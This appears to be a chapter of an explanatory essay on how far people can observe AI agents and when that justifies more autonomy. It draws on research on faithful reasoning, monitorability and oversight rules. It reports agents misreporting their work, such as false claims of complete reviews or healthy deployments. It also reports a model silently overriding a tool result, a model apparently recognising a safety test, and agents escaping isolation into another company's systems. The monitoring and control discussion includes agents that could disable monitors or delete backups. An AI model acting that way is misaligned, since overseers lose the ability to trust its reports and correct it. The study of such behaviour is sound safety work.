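The crew in Norman's fuel-leak example could overlook their control wheel, but its position necessarily matched what the autopilot was doing. The plans, progress notes and final reports that an AI agent shows its user are less reliable evidence, because they are mostly text the agent wrote about itself. Because the same model produces both the work and the description, an agent that has misunderstood a task will probably repeat the misunderstanding when it describes the result. If the description is fluent, the user may trust the agent more despite the error.

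### Four kinds of evidence

A user or investigator can draw on four kinds of evidence about an agent's work, each with a different origin:

| Evidence | Who or what produces it | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | The software that runs the agent | Which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and what came back | Why the agent acted, or whether the result is what the user needed |
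| Summary | The agent, usually after the work | What the agent presents as done, in a form that is quick to read | Whether the work was really done |
| Reasoning trace | The agent's model, during the work | Plans, assumptions and doubts that the model wrote down | Reasoning that the model did without writing it down |
| Internal reading | Researchers' tools, from the numbers inside the model | Ideas that influence the model but appear nowhere in its text | Reliable details, because the tools sometimes invent them |

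Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case in which a user gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

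The answer was right, so a user who checked the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. Only the log showed that the tool had returned something else. The log could not show why the model ignored this result, but the model's internal activity suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. If the tool had been reporting a laboratory measurement instead of a sum, the same behavior could have replaced a correct result with a wrong guess.

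Anthropic's permission classifier judges an agent's actions without seeing its explanations, but developers often read only the summary.

### How often agents' reports are wrong

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models by asking agents to review collections of files, for instance to audit a billing service for security problems. They chose collections small enough for each model to take in. They asked the agents to describe the scope of their review, then checked the logs to see which files each agent had looked at. The standard was lenient, since seeing one distinctive line counted as looking at the whole file.

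The table gives the results for four of the models and for all 1,140 runs:

| Model | Looked at every file | Missed some and disclosed it | Missed some and didn't disclose it | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

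At most 47% of agents' claims to have looked at every file were true, because false claims were more common than complete reviews. Agents that made the claim falsely missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement. Grok-4.6 left the user with a misleading impression in 62% of its runs, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5, even though Grok-4.6 did much better on false claims.

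Reviewing a long list of files encourages shortcuts, so these rates may not apply to other work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports that coding agents gave to real developers. Of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. Their other figures imply that about a fifth of individual claims were false or unsupported in this way.

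Agents made many of these claims after doing real work. One agent sent a fix to a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check that passed had run on the previous version. Another agent added code to create missing database tables and said that this would ensure they existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it should have run.

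Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. The share may be lower in agents' reports generally, because users are more likely to notice a program that still fails than a wrong explanation of why it failed. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out each problem they caught.

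Agents' reports of failure seem more dependable than their reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested how well coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the records, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure contradicted the records. With only 21 such reports, their true error rate could still be as high as about 13%, but a user short of time would do better to check claims of success first.

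A program can do much of this checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, each report together with the agent's earlier actions. It found 60% of the unfaithful claims when asked only to look for them, and 87% when they also gave it a list of common kinds of misreporting. With the list, about nine in ten of its alarms were correct. It also quoted the evidence for each judgement, so a person could check an alarm without reading the whole log.

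Checking against a log has limits too. A log may show that a file's contents reached the model but not whether the model used them. It may also show that a test passed even though the test didn't cover what the user cared about.

### Testing whether a reasoning trace is faithful

A log can't show whether an agent's stated reasons are the real ones. A reasoning trace is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they look for inconsistencies in the model's behavior.

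In a common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning trace mentions the hint. If hints change 40 answers and 10 of those traces mention them, the model scores 25%.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

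At rates like these, traces are better for finding a problem than for ruling one out, because a hint's absence from a trace is only weak evidence that it had no influence. Suppose a hint influences half of a model's answers, and appears in the trace for a quarter of those answers and never otherwise. Before reading a trace, an observer should put the chance that the hint influenced the answer at 50%. That chance falls only to 43% if the hint is absent from the trace, but rises to 100% if it appears.

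The score also depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An average over both kinds would not describe either one accurately, and someone watching for harmful influences might learn much more from the traces than the average suggests.

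*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models also give unfaithful reasons without artificial hints, by looking for contradictions in their answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also yes when asked whether the second is longer than the first, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

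Hint tests mainly detect reasons a model makes up for an answer it has already chosen. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that other failures need other tests. Researchers can alter a reasoning trace partway through and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written steps may not have affected the answer. They can also reword a trace while keeping its meaning. If the model then does worse, its performance depended on something in the exact wording that a reader couldn't see.

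Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to October 2026 and found that none of them reported a full set of these tests. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's traces are less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. The companies measure faithfulness differently, so these results don't show which company's traces are more faithful.

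### Why readable reasoning is useful but fragile

A trace can be useful without being completely faithful. Someone watching for misconduct doesn't need to know every influence on an answer, only whether the agent is about to do something it shouldn't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how well observers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

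*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for monitoring traces, also called chains of thought. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute, argues that systems that reason in human language give people a rare chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They also say that the method will miss some misbehaviour, should be used alongside other safeguards, and may not last.

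Traces may be more informative about hard tasks than hint tests suggest. A model can use a hint in a single step without writing it down. But according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, standard models can't carry out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them out. On a hard enough problem, then, writing the trace is part of how the model does the work.

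In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues tested how much reasoning traces help one model monitor others. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of problem cases it flagged by the share of harmless cases it cleared, so guessing at random scores 0.25 and flagging everything scores zero. A monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers, and one that saw all three did better still. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor.

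In 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to run in isolation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its monitoring of reasoning traces would probably have caught the break-in if the monitoring had been running. That is the company's own judgement, but it fits the results of the experiment.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three levels at which this kind of monitoring can fail. The trace may leave out the relevant information, it may present it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge information that is clearly stated.

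Missing information is the most serious of these, because a better monitor can't recover it, and it is also the most worrying in the newest models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Press reports attribute this to a new design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed that explanation. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its traces were still readable and informative. The traces from a company's models could therefore become more faithful while containing less of the reasoning.

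Traces can also become harder to read. When OpenAI published an account of misbehaviour by some of its agents, it printed plain-language translations next to the agents' own reasoning. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that OpenAI thought readers would struggle with the original.

Training a model on how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative, so the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to train it only to produce better outputs and actions. The Forum also does not recommend publishing raw traces, since an audience might pressure developers to tidy them up, which could make them less informative for everyone. Users may not lose much without raw traces, because there is little evidence that seeing a model's reasoning helps them catch errors. As a compromise, Davies and Bearman suggest that developers give raw traces to qualified outsiders, such as government bodies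 and accredited researchers.

The decline may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models to be monitorable improved their traces, including in models whose monitorability had already degraded. Researchers do not yet know how well the improvement survives further training, or whether it holds as models learn to do more without writing anything down.

### Translating internal activity into text

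If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, observers have to look inside it. While a language model works, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers called activations, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a system to translate into English.

The system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. The researchers train both parts to make the rebuilt numbers as close to the originals as possible. They score the result as

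1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt numbers) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 means the description was no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The systems in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions contained a good deal of information about the activations.

A description can score well without being true, and many contain invented claims. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the system might name a king whom the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring words. The translator is itself a language model, so its account may also be fluent but wrong.

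Researchers can test the descriptions in ways that an ordinary user can't test an agent's summary. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted it back into numbers, and used those numbers to adjust the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match. This suggests that the description had captured something the model was using.

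Descriptions can also lead investigators to evidence they can check directly. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the users for Russian speakers, so the researchers looked through its training data and found questions translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

The most important use of activation descriptions is to find what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. It never wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model behaved well because it recognised a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in real use.

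Nobody can check directly whether the model "believed" this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such descriptions appeared where expected. The descriptions were more common in tests than in real use, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method flagged only two of 50 records of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests.

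These tools are now part of Anthropic's routine safety work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to research that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

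Lindsey reports more progress in translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on this work on its live systems. The team does not yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

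## When observability justifies giving a system more autonomy

A monitor that misses some errors can still be good enough to let a system do more on its own. A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, shows when this is true.

### A rule for one task

Compared with approving every step, giving a system more autonomy pays if

G − c − pL(1 − dr) > 0

G is the effort people save by no longer approving each step, and c is the effort they spend watching the system instead. A serious error occurs with probability p and causes a loss of L. Someone notices it in time with probability d, and can then undo it with probability r. Avoiding lasting harm requires both, which has probability dr.

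Suppose an AI agent updates a company's customer records. Approving every step takes a clerk four minutes per task, while following the agent's log takes half a minute. One task in 100 contains a serious error, which takes 500 minutes to repair unless the clerk notices it in time and restores the old records. All amounts in the table are in minutes per task.

| Situation | d | r | Cost of watching | Expected loss from errors | Net gain over approving every step |
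|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody watches | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| The clerk watches | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | +0.9 |
| The clerk's attention halves | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 | −0.3 |
| Nobody can undo errors | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | −1.5 |

The agent is equally reliable in all four rows, so its ability doesn't explain why autonomy is worthwhile in only one. When the clerk's attention halves, as it easily might after weeks without an error, watching is still better than not watching, but approving every step is better than either. The last row is the worst because the clerk spends time noticing damage that nobody can repair.

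With these numbers, autonomy is worth granting once dr exceeds 0.3. Observability raises d, and a display that people can read quickly also lowers c. Directability raises r if it lets someone stop the agent while the damage is still reversible. Trust isn't a variable in the rule and matters only because it affects how closely the clerk watches and what the clerk believes p to be.

A program can also do the monitoring. Anthropic's permission classifier blocks actions before they take effect, so r is close to 1 for the errors it catches. It missed 17% of real overreaching actions in the company's test. If it missed the same share of errors here and took half a minute per task, the net gain would be about 2.7 minutes. Even if it missed 30%, the gain would be 2 minutes. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring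 adds about 20% in computing overhead. That could be a small expense for an agent whose computing costs much less than a clerk's time.

### When approval misses errors too

The rule assumes that a person who approves every step catches every serious error, which the experiments with coding agents and assistants contradict. If approval catches only a share a of the errors, it has losses of its own, and the rule becomes

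G − c − pL(a − dr) > 0

Participants in Yan's experiment blocked 60% of overreaching actions when every action needed their approval. If the clerk also blocked 60%, the net gains in the table would become 1.0, 2.9, 1.7 and 0.5 minutes, so autonomy would be worthwhile in every row, even with nobody watching.

However, a clerk who approves steps without reading them spends less than four minutes on them. Suppose the clerk takes half a minute and catches 13.6% of errors, the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. Leaving the agent alone would then be 0.2 minutes worse than this careless approval, while watching it at the original level of attention would be 1.7 minutes better. A positive result only means that more autonomy is better than the existing approval process. If that process is bad enough, the company might do better not to give the agent the job at all.

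The rule also uses average losses, which can hide the risk of a disaster. An error that happens once in 100 tasks and loses 500 minutes has the same expected loss as one that happens once in 100,000 tasks and loses 500,000 minutes. A small company could treat the first as a routine loss, but the second might put it out of business.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates an agent's safety score in much the same way, from the chance that it breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. But the paper treats safety as a hard limit and leaves this score out of its overall reliability rating, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. A company could do the same by using the decision rule only for actions whose worst outcome it could survive.

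### What a clean record can show

Watching also produces a record of how often the system goes wrong, which people can use to estimate its true error rate, p. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n clean runs an observer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs.

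This assumes that the observer would have noticed any error. If the observer notices only a share d of the errors, the limit rises to 3/(nd), and showing a rate below 0.1% takes 5,000 runs when d is 0.6. Errors noticed too late to undo still count towards d, so d may be higher than the share noticed in time to undo. A record with one known error can still show a rate below 0.1% if it covers about 4,700 runs and detection is perfect.

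For the customer records, watching is better than approving every step once p is below about 1.35%. At d = 0.6, the clerk would need about 370 clean runs to show this. Watching costs more than it saves only when p is below about 0.21%, so the clerk would need about 2,400 clean runs to justify stopping. Once the clerk stops watching, the record of runs stops growing, so it would be wise to keep checking a few tasks at random.

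A clean record can't establish very low rates of catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by experience alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or 82 years for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft each flying ten hours a day. Regulators therefore also use other evidence. For example, the US nuclear regulator uses models of thousands of possible reactor failures.

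### When a clean record misleads

The calculation assumes that past and future runs are samples from the same process. That stops being true when people give the agent harder tasks because it did well on easy ones, or when the developer replaces the underlying model.

A more accurate model is not necessarily more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. One of their measures is consistency, which they calculate for each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at a tenth has the same average success rate as one that succeeds at each of the ten tasks 90% of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.64. A supervisor could let the first agent do the nine tasks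 freely and require approval for the tenth, but could not divide the second agent's tasks this way because it fails equally often at all of them.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to test how far support for a recommendation extends. Suppose a model recommends supplier A over supplier B. They ask the same question several more times, then reword it or change the order of the options. They then test more specific cases, such as an urgent order, and finally broader or related ones. The recommendation's grade depends on how far through these tests it holds. Independent human judges also tended to agree more with recommendations that had higher grades.

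A test like this could show a company that a good record with routine orders may not carry over to urgent ones. But it only measures whether a recommendation is stable, and a stable recommendation can still be wrong.

A record is also misleading if the system behaves differently when someone is watching. Even 5,000 clean runs under observation would then reveal little about how it behaves unobserved. Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity suggested that it had recognised one safety test as artificial, so the possibility isn't far-fetched. One precaution is to log every run and choose which to review only after they finish, so that the agent can't tell which will be reviewed. This is slow. If people review 10% of runs and notice 60% of the errors in them, d is 0.06, and showing an error rate below 0.1% takes 50,000 clean runs.

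The supervisor can also cause the problem. As supervisors pay less attention, they record fewer errors, and the system appears to improve. Planting known errors from time to time, as Anthropic did with its testers, measures d directly.

### Whether watching replaces trust

If the clerk could notice and undo every error, dr would be 1 and the decision rule would no longer depend on the agent's error rate. On this view, watching a system removes the need to trust it rather than calibrating that trust.

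The philosopher Onora O'Neill discussed a related problem with people and institutions in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that people need trust where they lack proof or guarantees, and that guarantees can't remove that need because people must then trust whoever provides them. A hospital's patients may rely on its auditors instead of its doctors, but if a second set of auditors checks the first, patients must trust the second set. She also doubted that transparency alone would restore trust, since it reduces secrecy but doesn't stop anyone from publishing misleading information.

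Similarly, a company that relies on a classifier to stop its agent from causing harm needs less trust in the agent but more in the classifier. This can still be progress, because the classifier is easier to test.

During a task, watching an agent can replace trust for the errors that someone can notice and undo. With d at 0.6 and r at 0.8, that is 48% of errors, and the clerk still depends on the agent not to make the other 52%. Over many tasks, watching can also calibrate trust, but only if the clerk keeps count of the errors. A clerk who fixes each error and then forgets it avoids some of the harm but doesn't learn how reliable the agent is.

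### How observation and control affect people

Research in economics shows that watching or restricting people can make their work worse. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), Andrea Prat modelled an expert who wants to appear able. An employer benefits from seeing the consequences of the expert's decisions but can be worse off seeing the decisions themselves, because the expert may then ignore useful private information and do what people expect of an able expert.

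Suppose the right advice on an investment is "hold" in 60% of cases and "sell" in the rest. An able analyst always knows which is right, while a weaker one has hunches that are right 75% of the time. A weaker analyst who followed every hunch would say "sell" in 45% of cases, and an able one in 40%. An employer who sees only the advice would therefore take "sell" as a slight sign of weakness. This gives the weaker analyst a reason to suppress some hunches to sell, even though two thirds of them are right. If the employer saw only whether the advice had turned out well, the analyst would have no reason to suppress them.

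AI developers face a similar problem if they train a model on how its reasoning looks, whether or not the model cares about its reputation. Despite Prat's result, an employer still has reason to look at actions, because waiting for the consequences could mean losing a database.

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which one person had 120 points and could give some to a partner, who received double the amount. The partner could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum. When the available minimum was five points, people gave an average of about 25 if left free and about 12 if the minimum was imposed. When it was 20, the averages were nearly equal. Many people seem to have taken the restriction as a sign of distrust. The effect may be smaller than this suggests, because Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment and found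 that the hidden costs were usually too small to cancel the benefits of control.

These experiments are more relevant to the people who supervise programs than to the programs themselves, and they are not evidence that restricting a program would make it work less well. If a company required reviewers to open at least five logs a day, conscientious reviewers who used to open 15 might stop at five. The rule would then lower d, although it was meant to raise it.

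### Rules that tie autonomy to oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. This requirement is close to Woods and Sarter's principle that machines with more autonomy need to be more observable.

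The Act's requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 addresses both d and r in the decision rule. But it is mainly about what a design makes possible, and a person who can notice an error may still miss it. Xu (2025) adds another element, defining meaningful human control as the combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. Traceable responsibility gives someone a reason to look for the next error, although it doesn't reverse errors already made.

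Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its model to behave. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour improves. Until then, it wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given the model bad values without anyone noticing, including the model. It therefore wants people to be able to rightly trust Claude on the evidence they have, which may be less than the evidence Claude has.

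This comes close to a policy of calibrated trust, but the constitution does not specify an error rate or a number of clean runs that would justify more autonomy. It calls for much more caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back. The decision rule also supports caution here, since r would be zero and L could be enormous.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for the stages of research, employee use, and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether its monitors can detect unsafe actions, which amounts to measuring d before granting more freedom. It then examines alerts from employees'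 use before releasing the model, so each stage adds to the track record for the next.

OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent that takes one action a second could take 35 more in that time, and stopping it doesn't reverse those or any earlier actions. Output from the most capable research models also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. This is a sensible answer to Bainbridge's question about who will notice when an alarm fails, but it doesn't cover a control system that keeps running but misses things.

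OpenAI's proposals go further than its rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal, in which the first check shared by all developers would be how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would show that it had passed.

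Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models puts more weight on fixed limits. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that models must make their reasoning visible and must not conceal their actions, resist shutdown or expand the goals that operators give them. When a model delegates work to other agents, those agents must follow limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions. Without this rule, a model could avoid its limits by handing work to a less restricted agent. Microsoft is not yet training models on the draft. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, explains that the company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it from 2027.

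A rule that models must show their reasoning is hard to enforce when they can do more of that reasoning without writing it down. A rule that models must shut down when ordered to is easier to test, because engineers can give the order and see whether the model stops.

### Levels of autonomy and who should set them

None of these rules defines a standard scale of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), based on the role that remains for the user:

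| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user makes the decisions and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and carry out the work together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for something, such as a risky action |
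| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the user can follow its activity and stop it in an emergency |

The clerk who only watches the log is close to level 5, but can also restore the old records. That ability accounts for the whole difference between the gain of 0.9 minutes and the loss of 1.5 minutes, so the level alone doesn't determine whether an arrangement is safe. A level also describes the role people are supposed to play, so a user can be classed as an observer without ever looking at the log.

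Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a given environment. The developer would have to supply evidence that the agent behaves acceptably at that level. An outside body has less reason than the developer to judge the agent generously, and users would not each have to collect thousands of clean runs. But a certificate, like any other record, could go out of date as soon as the model or its tasks changed.

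### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues oppose building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set in advance. They argue that risks to people increase as people give up more control. They favour agents that leave people some control, which they accept can be useful.

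In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People checked the warning against other systems and found that it was wrong. If a machine had been free to respond by itself, it could have started a nuclear war.

Suppose an error by an early warning system could not be undone and would do a billion times as much harm as the saved effort is worth. Letting the system act unmonitored would be worthwhile only if the chance of an error were below one in a billion. Showing this would take about three billion error-free runs, all under the same conditions as a real emergency. Such a system faces very few real emergencies, so no realistic track record could justify its autonomy.

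The example is a weaker argument against full autonomy in general. A comparison with independent evidence prevented disaster in 1980, and a program could make that comparison too for less serious decisions. Although autonomy can add risk, a fully automatic system such as an airbag can be safer than one that waits for a person. An agent that rewrites its own test programs on an isolated computer with good backups might cause many errors without doing much harm.

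However, Mitchell and colleagues' definition narrows the disagreement, because an agent on an isolated computer and a coding agent whose permissions restrict what it can change both still work within limits that people chose. Their conclusion is most persuasive for agents that could remove those limits themselves. Such an agent might disable the monitor or delete the backups, reducing d or r to zero after people had relied on both in deciding to leave it alone.
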